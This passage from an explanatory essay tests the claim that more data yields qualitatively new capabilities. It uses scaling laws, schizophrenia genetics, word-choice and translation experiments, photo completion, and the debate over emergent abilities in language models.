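# Does more data give learning systems new capabilities? The claim that quantity becomes quality, and its evidence

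## The claim that more data changes what a system can do

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that recognises cats or translates sentences, developers collect photographs or pairs of sentences, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit these examples. More examples usually make the system more accurate, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more accurate than a small one. A stronger claim is that a large enough collection lets a system do things that it could not do at all with a smaller one. This claim spread with the enthusiasm for "big data" in the early 2010s and came back with large language models, which learn to write and answer questions by learning to predict the next word of a text.

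Kenneth Cukier, who wrote two books on big data with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford, claims in *Big Data and the Future of Business* that "the change in scale leads to a change in state." He argues partly by analogy, saying that the printing press was more than a faster way of copying books and the telegraph more than an improved carrier pigeon. These comparisons give his claim little support, because the telegraph works by a different mechanism from the pigeon, and the question is whether more data can change what a system can do without a new mechanism.

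Cukier's account of machine learning fits the claim better. Researchers had the idea in the 1950s, but it worked badly on real problems, which he attributes to a lack of data. His examples include self-driving cars, a program that found previously unknown warning signs in breast cancer tissue, and a dangerous interaction between two drugs, which Microsoft and several universities found by analyzing 82 million web searches. People who had searched for both drugs also searched for symptoms of high blood sugar 10% of the time, compared with 4 or 5% for people who had searched for only one. Cukier gives this result for only one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether 8 million searches would have worked as well. He gives results at several sizes for only one of his cases, a gene variant linked to schizophrenia.

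### Older forms of the idea

The idea that quantity turns into quality is much older than computers. Hegel's usual example was water, which stays liquid as it cools and then freezes at a certain point. Friedrich Engels made the passage of quantity into quality a law of dialectics, and Marx used it in *Capital* to explain why a sum of money must reach a certain size before its owner can become a capitalist. Engels also borrowed an example from Napoleon. Mameluke horsemen beat the French in small skirmishes but lost to them in large battles, because French discipline counted for more as the numbers grew. The advantage shifts gradually from one side to the other, with no abrupt change like freezing, but the outcome still reverses.

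The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its modern scientific form in "More Is Different", a 1972 essay that cites Marx near its end. Anderson argued that a complete knowledge of the laws governing single particles does not let anyone work out what a vast number of them will do together. New kinds of behaviour appear at each level of size and need their own concepts. Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a long review of the idea across the sciences, treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence. For example, a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. McKenzie lists discontinuity among the features that people associate with emergence, but nobody has established that it is necessary or sufficient for novelty. A "change in state" may therefore be gradual, although the phrase makes most people think of water freezing, which is abrupt.

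The analogy with physics is also imperfect because training examples don't interact with one another as gold atoms do. They act on a separate model, and "more" refers to how much data that model has taken in. Anderson's argument therefore makes it reasonable to look for qualitative change as data grows, but does little to show that it happens.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to AI in 2022. He argued that people should expect machine-learning systems to change qualitatively as they scale, and that forecasters who only extend trend lines will therefore miss important developments. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium is a sharp case, because a chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a critical mass. Economic specialisation is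 gradual. A large town can support a full-time smith, unlike a band of hunter-gatherers, but no particular population size marks the boundary.

Steinhardt gave four examples from AI. First, cheaper storage made learning from data practical. IBM's first statistical translation system, published in 1988, learned from 2.87 million sentences when storage had only just become affordable. Later, better hardware and bigger datasets let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. Language models then began to pick up tasks from a few examples in their instructions, and small networks turned out to generalise abruptly after very long training. He conceded that four cases are thin evidence and that he might have selected them unfairly, so he relied on other sciences, above all biology, where he found such changes everywhere.

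This argument has some force when applied to scale in general, but it is much weaker when applied to data. Storage prices, processor speed, model size and training time account for most of the change in these stories, and none of them describes a case where only the number of examples increased.

### What "qualitatively new" can mean

A capability here is a task that a trained system performs clearly better than chance, or well enough for some stated use. The claim that more data produced a new capability can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

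The weakest reading is *crossing a useful level*. Performance improves steadily with more data and eventually passes a level that people care about. For example, a translation program becomes good enough to sell when it goes from garbling every other sentence to garbling one in fifty. To support this reading, a researcher needs a curve of performance against data and a reason for choosing the level, preferably one chosen before seeing the results. Researchers can forecast the crossing by extending the early part of the curve, but its consequences may still be large.

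A stronger claim is that performance makes a *sharp jump*, rising far faster over a short range of data than the rest of the curve predicts. Showing this requires measurements on both sides of the jump and several within it, a prediction made from the smaller data sizes alone, and enough repeated runs to rule out luck. The score must also be able to change smoothly. A student who gains one mark a week will appear to leap if the school reports only pass or fail. The dispute over "emergent abilities" in language models is largely about whether the scores meet this condition.

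The strongest reading is a *change of method*, in which a system with more data solves the task differently, for example by applying a rule of arithmetic instead of recalling stored answers. An overall score can't establish this. Researchers have to test the system on cases where the rule and the recalled answer differ, or examine its internals to identify the computation it performs. A jump is not a reliable sign of a change of method, because a rule may replace recall gradually and, as Cukier's schizophrenia example shows, a jump can occur while the method stays the same.

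### Learning curves and scaling laws

The basic instrument for all of this is the learning curve, a plot of performance against data volume, meaning the number of training examples. For many systems the curve follows a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

L(D) = E + B / D^b

L is the system's error. For a language model, it is the "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. D is the number of examples, and E is the error that remains however much data the system gets. B / D^b is the reducible error. B sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as D grows.

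If D grows tenfold, the reducible error falls to 10^(−b) of its former value. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports a b of 0.236 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Since 10^(−0.236) is about 0.58, a tenfold increase in text removes about 42% of the reducible error, and a thousandfold increase removes about 80%.

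The total error moves much less than this. The best-known scaling law for language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla law, has an extra term for model size. The extra term is there, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, because a model with few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) cannot represent all the patterns in language. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the original fit with precise constants, where N is the number of parameters and D counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

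L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

Raising the training text of a one-billion-parameter model from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens cuts the data term by nearly half, from 0.58 to 0.30. The total falls by only about a tenth, from 2.63 to 2.36, because the extra data doesn't reduce the model-size term, which stays at 0.36, or the floor.

Researchers do not agree on b, even for the same experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law to 240 of the original data points and got 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, four standard errors from the published figure. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, got 0.378 from their own reanalysis and found that the result of nearly all their fits depended on the range of sizes they included. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds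 that b should be one third.

| Source of b | b | Reducible error left after 10 times more data | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* | 0.236 | 58% | 19 times |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.285 | 52% | 11 times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 46% | 8 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 43% | 7 times |
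| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.378 | 42% | 6 times |

Researchers disagree about where the exponent comes from. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive it from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. Their formula has no free parameters and matched the curves of models they trained on two quite different text collections. Liu and Gore think the exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities, and that the details of the text mostly affect B. They allow that each account may hold at a different stage of training, with the text's statistics mattering more early on.

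It makes little difference to Cukier's claim who is right. On a power law, each tenfold increase in data reduces the loss by the same proportion, and no point on the curve marks a change from one state to another. If a system whose loss follows this formula still acquires a new capability, the novelty must arise somewhere between the loss and the task. The task may have a threshold, the scoring may impose one, or the model may reorganise internally in a way that the loss doesn't show because it is an average over billions of words.

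### Changing the data and nothing else

Results at two sizes are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, because a straight line, a power law and a sudden step can all fit two points exactly. The formula above has three unknowns (E, B and b), so fitting it takes results at three sizes, and testing it takes at least one more.

A harder problem is that data, model size and computing power usually increase together, so an observer who sees only the final result cannot tell which of them caused it. Statisticians call this confounding. Cukier asks whether memory, processors, algorithms or cheaper chips made self-driving cars possible. He answers no each time, but then grants that all of them helped. The volume of data also tends to rise with its diversity, the range of sources and situations that the examples cover. Ten million more sentences of parliamentary debate add less variety than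 ten million from novels, recipes and court records.

In language modelling, the effects of more data and more computation are hard to separate, partly because of arithmetic. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so at a fixed model size, ten times more text, read once, means ten times more computation. Published exponents have the same problem. For the value of 0.236, the researchers first found the best loss and the best amount of text for each computing budget, with text and model size growing together as the budget rose. They then calculated the data exponent by assuming that the contributions of text and model size add up, rather than measuring it directly in runs where only the amount of text changed.

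When a model trains on each text only once, more data also means more training steps. Liu and Gore suspect that most of the improvement comes from the extra steps. If they are right, once a collection is big and varied enough, training on it again could bring much of the gain that people now credit to fresh text.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) held the data fixed at 200 million tokens of web text and let everything else grow. Under the standard recipe, repeating the data too many times or making the model too large eventually worsened predictions on new text, because the model was fitting accidents of its training text. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small, to as much as 30 times its usual setting. With this change, the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell steadily as models grew,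 towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.34, and further tuning lowered it to 3.27.

So a fixed stock of text imposes a limit that extra computation cannot overcome, which counts against the strongest version of the idea that training steps are what matter. But the limit also depends on the training recipe. The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best one.

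Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, varied model size and the amount of unique text separately, with five sizes and four amounts between 100 and 400 million tokens. Going from 100 to 400 million tokens helped larger models more, whereas it would have helped every model equally if the contributions of size and data simply added up. They trained the models on the same text many times, and an additive formula may do better when all the text is new. Where the effect holds, the contribution of data depends on model size, so a fair test needs a learning curve at more than one model size.

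### The gene variant that appeared at 35,000 cases

Cukier's schizophrenia example is a better test than most because researchers applied the same kind of analysis at three sample sizes. He took it from the Executive Office of the President's review *Big Data* (2014), which took it from a talk by the geneticist Manolis Kellis. Researchers could not detect a certain gene variant with 3,500 cases (people with schizophrenia). With 10,000 cases they could identify it weakly, and with 35,000 it was "suddenly statistically significant". Kellis described "an inflection point at which everything changes."

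The work behind this is a genome-wide association study, in which researchers compare people with and without the disorder at a great many places in the genome and test whether one version of the DNA at each place is more common among the patients. They report each result as a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error. *ENIGMA and the individual* explains that such a study amounts to about a million independent tests, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, the usual 5% divided by a million. That corresponds to a z-score of about 5.45.

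As researchers recruit more people, the standard error of a variant's estimated effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the true effect stays the same. The expected z-score, which is the effect divided by its standard error, therefore grows with the square root of the sample size. Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, checked this rule on cholesterol data by cutting a large study down to smaller samples, and the scores shrank as predicted.

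Suppose, then, that a variant just reaches 5.45 with 35,000 cases, and that the number of healthy controls rises in proportion:

z(n) = 5.45 × √(n / 35,000)

The expected score is 2.9 with 10,000 cases and 1.7 with 3,500. A score of 2.9 would count as significant in a single experiment, but in a million tests about 3,600 places would score that high by chance, which fits Kellis's "weakly identifiable" fairly well. About 85,000 places would reach 1.7 by chance, so that score could not single out the variant.

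The expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of cases, so each additional patient adds slightly less than the one before, including around 35,000. A researcher who records only "found" or "not found" still sees a nearly abrupt change, because the score has to pass a cut-off. Real scores scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of one, so the variant has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of passing the cut-off with 3,500 cases, 0.6% with 10,000, 50% with 35,000 and 99% with 70,000.

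Whether 35,000 cases was a turning point can be checked independently against the field's history. If it was, the number of genome regions known to be linked to schizophrenia should depart from its earlier trend near that number of cases. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Schizophrenia's Genetic "Skyline" Rising* (2014), counted 5 regions in 2011 and 108 in 2014, the latter from nearly 37,000 cases. Between those years, a study of about 21,000 cases found 22, according to *Recent genetic findings in schizophrenia and their therapeutic relevance*. The count reached 287 in 2022, with 76,755 cases, according to the Broad Institute's *Two large studies reveal genes and genome regions that influence schizophrenia risk*.

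The first 21,000 cases yielded about one region per thousand. Between 21,000 and 37,000 cases, each additional thousand yielded about five, and between 37,000 and 77,000, about four and a half. The curve starts flat, bends upwards and then runs nearly straight. The studies differ in their patients and controls, so small differences in slope mean little, but there is no sign of a break at 35,000.

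The upward bend is real, and it occurs because schizophrenia involves a great many variants with small effects, each of which passes the cut-off at its own sample size. Zhu and colleagues found that the significant variants pass it by only a small margin, compared with those for heart disease or cholesterol. When so many variants are close to the cut-off, a moderately larger study brings many more of them past it.

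Many of the new regions had already shown weaker signals, below the significance threshold, in the smaller study. *Analyses of GWAS and Sub‐Threshold Loci* examines a study of 40,675 cases that found 52 regions missing from the smaller study's list of 108. Of these 52, 28 overlapped with regions that had shown the weaker signals.

People who describe the breakthrough also place it at different sample sizes. Harvard Catalyst's *putting big data to work*, reporting a talk by the psychiatrist Steven Hyman, says that the search "came up empty" until researchers had analysed 10,000 patients. Kellis puts the turning point at 35,000 cases, and *ENIGMA and the individual* describes a "quantum leap" once samples passed 75,000 people. Some of the difference comes from whether one counts only patients or everyone in the study. Even so, if this were a true change of state, the accounts should agree more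 closely on the sample size at which it happened.

Only one of the possible readings, *crossing a useful level*, fits the example. The level is a sensible one, since a geneticist who followed up every score of 2.9 would pursue many false leads, and with 287 regions researchers could see that the risk is concentrated in genes active in neurons. But the test and the variant's effect on the disorder were the same at 3,500 cases as at 35,000. The timing could also be calculated. *Sample Size for Successful Genome-Wide Association Study of Major Depressive Disorder* uses a statistical model of variant effects to estimate that a schizophrenia study needs about 7,000 effective cases to find the first significant variant, 18,000 to find ten and 51,000 to find a hundred. For major depression, the same method gives 34,000 for the first and 118,000 for a hundred, so a depression researcher with 20,000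 cases and no findings would have had good reason to keep recruiting.

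## Web-scale text and photographs, 2001 to 2009

The schizophrenia studies added patients to a fixed statistical test. In 2001 two Microsoft researchers who wanted a better grammar checker similarly gave existing learning programs more text before inventing a cleverer method. At the time, researchers in language processing compared their methods on training texts of about a million words, and hardly anyone had checked whether the comparisons held for larger ones. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) extended the comparison to a billion words.

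### Choosing between "then" and "than"

Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program is given a sentence with the word blanked out and picks one from the set. Nobody has to label the training examples, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Banko and Brill collected news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature for training, and tested the programs on a separate million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They drew each smaller training set from all the sources in proportion, so the mix stayed the same as the amount of text grew.

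The simplest of their four programs was a lookup table. Given "more ___ ever", it picks the word that most often stood between "more" and "ever" in the training text. If that pair never occurred there, it uses the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and finally picks whichever word is more common overall. The other three (naive Bayes, the perceptron and winnow) weigh many clues from a wider stretch of the sentence, including parts of speech.

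Average accuracy across ten sets of words rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, up to a billion, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed about two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which removed a little under half. The line must eventually bend because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and over this range it is hard to distinguish from a power law.

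Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, also plots the curve for winnow over the first million words on a linear axis, where it seems to level off. A logarithmic curve always looks this way on a linear axis, because going from half a million words to a million is only one doubling. Someone who stopped at a million words would have concluded that more text was hardly worth collecting.

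The ranking of the programs changed too. The lookup table was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, probably because the only clues it uses are the two neighbouring words. The worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. Combining the votes of several programs raised accuracy with small training sets but lowered it with the largest ones, where the programs' mistakes overlapped more. When one program in a pair was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time at a million words and 16% at a billion.

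This resembles Engels's example of the Mamelukes, in which a gradual increase in the number of soldiers changed which side won. Each program improved steadily with more data, but some improved faster than others, so the best program for a billion words was different from the best one for a million. The extra data did not give any program a new way of working.

Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In another 42%, the nearby words did not show which word was correct. "It's like you're king of the hill" is an example, since "your king" would also be good English. More text cannot correct these mistakes unless the program also gets a different kind of clue.

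The labels in the additional text also had to be correct. Banko and Brill had programs trained on a million words label more text, and kept only the examples on which ten versions agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% with 100 million words of this text but fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

### Translation with counts from the web

Translation gave researchers a way to use far more text. The statistical systems of the 2000s chose the English sentence with the highest product of two scores:

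P(English sentence) × P(foreign sentence | English sentence)

The first score measures how likely the sentence is as English, and a system can learn it from any English text. The second measures how well the two sentences correspond, and a system can learn it only from existing translations, which are scarce. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality kept rising as his team enlarged the English text to well over a trillion words.

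*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes the method behind these results. The language model is a very large table of how often each short sequence of words occurs in the training text. To estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "the red", the program divides the count of "the red wheelbarrow" by the count of "the red". But a good phrase may never occur in that text, and a probability of zero would rule out every sentence containing it.

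The refined remedy for missing sequences at the time was Kneser-Ney smoothing, which takes a little probability from the sequences in the table and shares it among the missing ones, so that the probabilities still add up to one. This takes a lot of computation on a large collection. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application with the same title as their paper, describe a rule that needs less computation, which they called Stupid Backoff. When a sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty. Suppose a missing three-word sequence ends in "red wheelbarrow", which occurs 200 times, while "red" occurs a million times. If the penalty is 0.4, the score is 0.4 × 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.00008. These scores do not add up to one, so they are not true probabilities.

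With little text, Stupid Backoff gave worse translations than Kneser-Ney smoothing, but the gap narrowed as the text grew. One likely reason is that a larger table has fewer missing sequences, so the method of handling them matters less. Stupid Backoff also needed less computation, so the team could apply it to 1.8 trillion words, far more than they could practically process with Kneser-Ney smoothing.

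Brants and colleagues found that translation quality rose steadily as they added text. Each doubling of news text added about half a point of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15 points, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount. The model in such a system is a table of the data, so an experimenter cannot easily vary the model's size and the amount of data separately.

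Saphra and colleagues note that BLEU gains have followed the logarithm of data volume in every era of machine translation. They add that BLEU may favour systems built from memorised phrases, because it rewards matching phrases. Google's statistical system was still a phrase table when the company retired it, after about a decade of growth in data. The abrupt change came when new hardware made neural networks practical and they replaced the tables. These networks learn their own internal representation of a sentence.

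### Examples in place of rules

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, made a general argument from results like these. They wanted researchers to stop looking for elegant theories of language and use the enormous collections of data available on the web.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" concedes that there are infinitely many possible sentences and, for practical purposes, unlimited possible photographs, but argues that people care about only a finite number of distinctions between them. A collection of a billion or so examples may therefore contain something close to every case a system will meet, and the system can look up what to do without rules for producing new cases. The paper recommends keeping rare examples, because together they make up a large part of web data. It accepts that web text is full of mistakes but argues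 that the amount of text more than makes up for them.

They also say that many tasks seem to have a "threshold of sufficient data", which is close to Cukier's change of state.

The earlier experiments support only part of this argument. Winnow and the perceptron are simple programs that rely on many specific clues, and they did well with more text, as Halevy and colleagues would expect. The lookup table, which comes closest to pure memorisation, performed worst at a billion words. More than half of winnow's remaining mistakes involved clues missing from that text, so it did not contain every case even for ten small sets of English words.

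Halevy and colleagues also say that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. That comparison changes both the model and the amount of data, so it doesn't show how an elaborate model would do with the larger collection. Neural translation later showed that a more elaborate system could make better use of large collections than a phrase table.

For the threshold itself, they give one example, a program that repairs photographs.

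### Filling holes in photographs

Deleting a rubbish truck from a photograph leaves a hole, which earlier programs filled by extending textures from the rest of the picture. This works for grass or sky, but it cannot supply a missing roof if the picture has no other roof to copy. Hays and Efros (2007), in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, searched for something that would fit the hole among about 2.3 million photographs downloaded from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mainly of landscapes, cities and travel.

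The program first looks for similar scenes. It divides each photograph into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly edges run in six directions, at five levels of detail, in each cell. These 480 numbers are called a gist descriptor. The program adds the rough colour of each cell, then compares the damaged picture, excluding the hole, with the whole collection and keeps the 200 closest scenes. Two pictures with nearly the same layout of edges and colours usually show the same sort of place, so the program can find similar scenes without labelled photographs or the ability to recognise objects. Hays and Efros warn that this holds only when the match is very close, which is why the method needs so many photographs.

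Next, the program tries each of these scenes in different positions and at three sizes to find the placement that best matches an 80-pixel band around the hole. It favors small shifts, since the scenes should already be roughly aligned.

Finally, the program joins the two pictures. It looks for a seam where light and dark change in the same way on both sides, and may cut away a little of the original to find one. Poisson blending then keeps the fine detail of the new patch but shifts its colours to match the surroundings. The program ranks the results, and the user chooses from the best 20.

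Hays and Efros showed 20 people a mixture of real photographs, their own completions and those of an earlier method, all based on the same 51 pictures. With unlimited time, viewers judged 37% of the new completions to be real, compared with 10% of the earlier method's and 87% of the real photographs. The last figure suggests that viewers were suspicious even of real photographs. After ten seconds, they had marked as fake 34% of the new completions, 69% of the earlier method's and 3% of the real photographs.

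The older method still did better on plain textures, because other photographs rarely contain exactly the same texture. The new program also failed on unusual scenes, for which it found no good match, and it sometimes pasted in half an object. But it could fill holes that earlier programs could not fill because the material they needed was not in the picture.

### Between ten thousand photographs and a million

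Halevy and colleagues took their threshold from a remark about the first step, scene matching. Hays and Efros report that their first experiments, with ten thousand photographs, were "very discouraging", and that a million brought "a qualitative leap in performance". They give no score for either size and no result for any size in between. The viewer study compared two methods, not two collection sizes, so it doesn't measure the effect of size. According to *Scene Completion*, researchers in Leiden who rebuilt the program also found ten thousand photographs too few, but this doesn't confirm the leap at a million.

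Some simple geometry shows how a gradual process could produce what Hays and Efros saw. Treat each photograph as a point in a space where similar scenes lie close together, and suppose that the points vary in d independent directions. The number of points within a distance r of a damaged picture is then roughly proportional to N × r^d, where N is the size of the collection. The nearest one lies at about the distance where this number reaches one, so:

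distance to the nearest match ∝ N^(−1/d)

This is a power law, like the scaling laws for language models, with an exponent of 1/d. If d is 10, going from ten thousand photographs to a million multiplies the distance to the nearest match by 100^(−1/10), or 0.63, which is a 37% reduction. The distance shrinks smoothly as photographs are added, with no sudden drop.

A viewer, however, judges only whether the completed picture looks right, and that judgement works like the geneticists' cut-off. Suppose a match is acceptable only within some fixed distance, and a collection of a million photographs contains one acceptable match on average. If the photographs are scattered at random, the chance that a collection of N photographs contains at least one acceptable match is 1 − e^(−N / 1,000,000).

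| Photographs | Distance to the nearest match (10,000 photographs = 1) | Chance of an acceptable match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.79 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.50 | over 99% |

The chance of success also rises without a sudden step. While it is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the collection, so twice as many photographs give nearly twice the chance. Someone who tried only the first and third sizes would see a program go from nearly always failing to usually working.

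Such an improvement is also hard to foresee from success rates alone. With ten thousand photographs and 51 test pictures, the chance of seeing no successes is about 60%, and a researcher who saw none would have no trend to extend. Measuring the distance to the nearest match would reveal the trend even while every completion failed, but the researcher would still have to find out how close a match viewers require.

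The benefit of adding photographs depends heavily on d, the number of independent directions in which they vary. A gist descriptor contains 480 numbers, and if photographs varied in 500 independent directions, having a hundred times more of them would bring the nearest match less than 1% closer. Searching a million photographs helps only because real scenes vary in far fewer directions. Hays and Efros consider it their main insight that there are not very many meaningfully different scenes, even though the number of possible images is effectively infinite.

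### The missing curve

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman measured what happens at the sizes in between. They collected 79 million pictures from the web by searching for 75,062 English nouns, and shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognise most scenes. They then checked how close a picture's nearest match was in collections of different sizes, using the correlation between the two pictures' pixels, which is 1 for a perfect match.

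The chance of finding a match with a correlation above 0.8 rose steadily with the size of the collection and reached about a third with all the pictures. It rose more slowly than in the table above, as expected when some scenes are common on the web and others are rare. Three people also judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same kind of thing, and the proportion that did rose rapidly once the correlation passed 0.8. The measurements therefore support both parts of the explanation, that matches improve gradually and that they become much more useful once they are close enough.

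Hays and Efros cite an earlier version of this work as showing an effect similar to their leap. Torralba and colleagues do say that the matches improve "dramatically", but their examples are collections of 7,900, 790,000 and 79 million pictures, each 100 times the size of the last. They point out that the improvement shows only when the collection is multiplied, rather than just added to. Their program also got gradually better at naming what was in a picture as the collection grew. They extended this trend in a straight line, on a logarithmic axis, to the roughly two billion images that Google's image search covered.

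With the full collection, Torralba and colleagues' program could detect people about as well as one designed to find faces, just by letting the 80 nearest matches vote. It had plenty of examples because people appeared in 23% of the pictures. Most kinds of object are much rarer, and the researchers expected even extremely large collections to contain very few examples of many of them. They still saw a need for more sophisticated methods for these objects. This is a second problem for the idea that a billion examples make rules unnecessary, since a collection that is nearly complete for people can still be far from complete for most other things.

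On this evidence, the photograph-repair program fits the *crossing a useful level* reading. Hays and Efros didn't take the measurements needed to show a sharp jump, and the closest available curve is smooth. The method can't have changed, because the program follows the same steps with ten thousand photographs as with a million. Its results could still be new in the ordinary sense, since a user with the larger collection can repair pictures that nobody could repair automatically before.

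### Three hundred million labelled images

By the 2010s, neural networks had replaced nearest-match programs for most work with images, but researchers still trained them on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. Gupta (2017), in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, reports that he and his colleagues at Google used 300 million. Software had assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team first trained networks on these images, a stage called pretraining, and then adapted them to other tasks, such as finding and outlining objects.

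Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, as it had for Banko and Brill's programs. On a standard object-detection test, the best network scored 37.4 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for the previous approach. If the whole gain came from using 300 times more images, each doubling added a little under 0.4 points. At that rate, another three points would take about 90 billion images, a number that only much later image-text models approached.

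Gupta thinks these results understate the value of the data, because the team used training settings designed for a million images and did not search for better ones. The benefit also depended on the size of the network. The additional images raised the score by 3 points for a network with 152 layers, but by only 1.87 points for one with 50.

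## Sudden abilities in large language models

Banko and Brill's word-choice programs and Google's translation system and image networks all improved by a similar amount each time their data grew by the same factor. The best-known evidence of sudden improvement comes from large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until a larger one did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They adapted the idea from Steinhardt's essay and Anderson's "More Is Different".

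Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting. The researcher writes a few solved examples of a task, adds a new problem, and lets the model continue the text without further training. On one set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations.

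Scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, followed a similar curve. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

A third test, Word in Context, checks whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Because scores had stayed flat as the models grew, GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. They were wrong, since Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design.

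### Larger models, same amount of text

Wei and colleagues plotted these abilities against computation and the number of parameters. They left out dataset size because many developers had trained every model in a family on the same amount of text.

Extra text can't explain the jumps within the GPT-3 and PaLM families, because the larger models weren't trained on more text than the smaller ones. Dividing the number of training operations by six times the number of parameters gives the amount of text used. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists 2.3 × 10^22 operations for GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10^23 at 175 billion, and both work out at about 295 billion tokens. PaLM's 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions both come to a little under 800 billion tokens.

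Two models in the same collection do differ in how much text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its earlier Gopher but took a similar amount of computation, so it must have been trained on about four times as much text. Both did far better than chance on MMLU. More text can therefore make up for a smaller model, at least to some extent, and Wei and colleagues accept that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. But two models are too few to show how abilities change as the amount of text grows, and we can learn very little about the effect of data volume from the most famous evidence for sudden abilities.

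### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. Its chance of getting a token right then rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only if every token in the answer is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of that is:

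chance of a perfect answer = (chance of getting one token right)^(number of tokens)

The exponent does the damage. Take a problem with ten steps and no partial credit:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 50% to 70% accuracy on each step is a large improvement but barely raises the test score, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 55 points. On a small test of 100 questions, a model that gets half the steps right will score exactly zero nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability at all.

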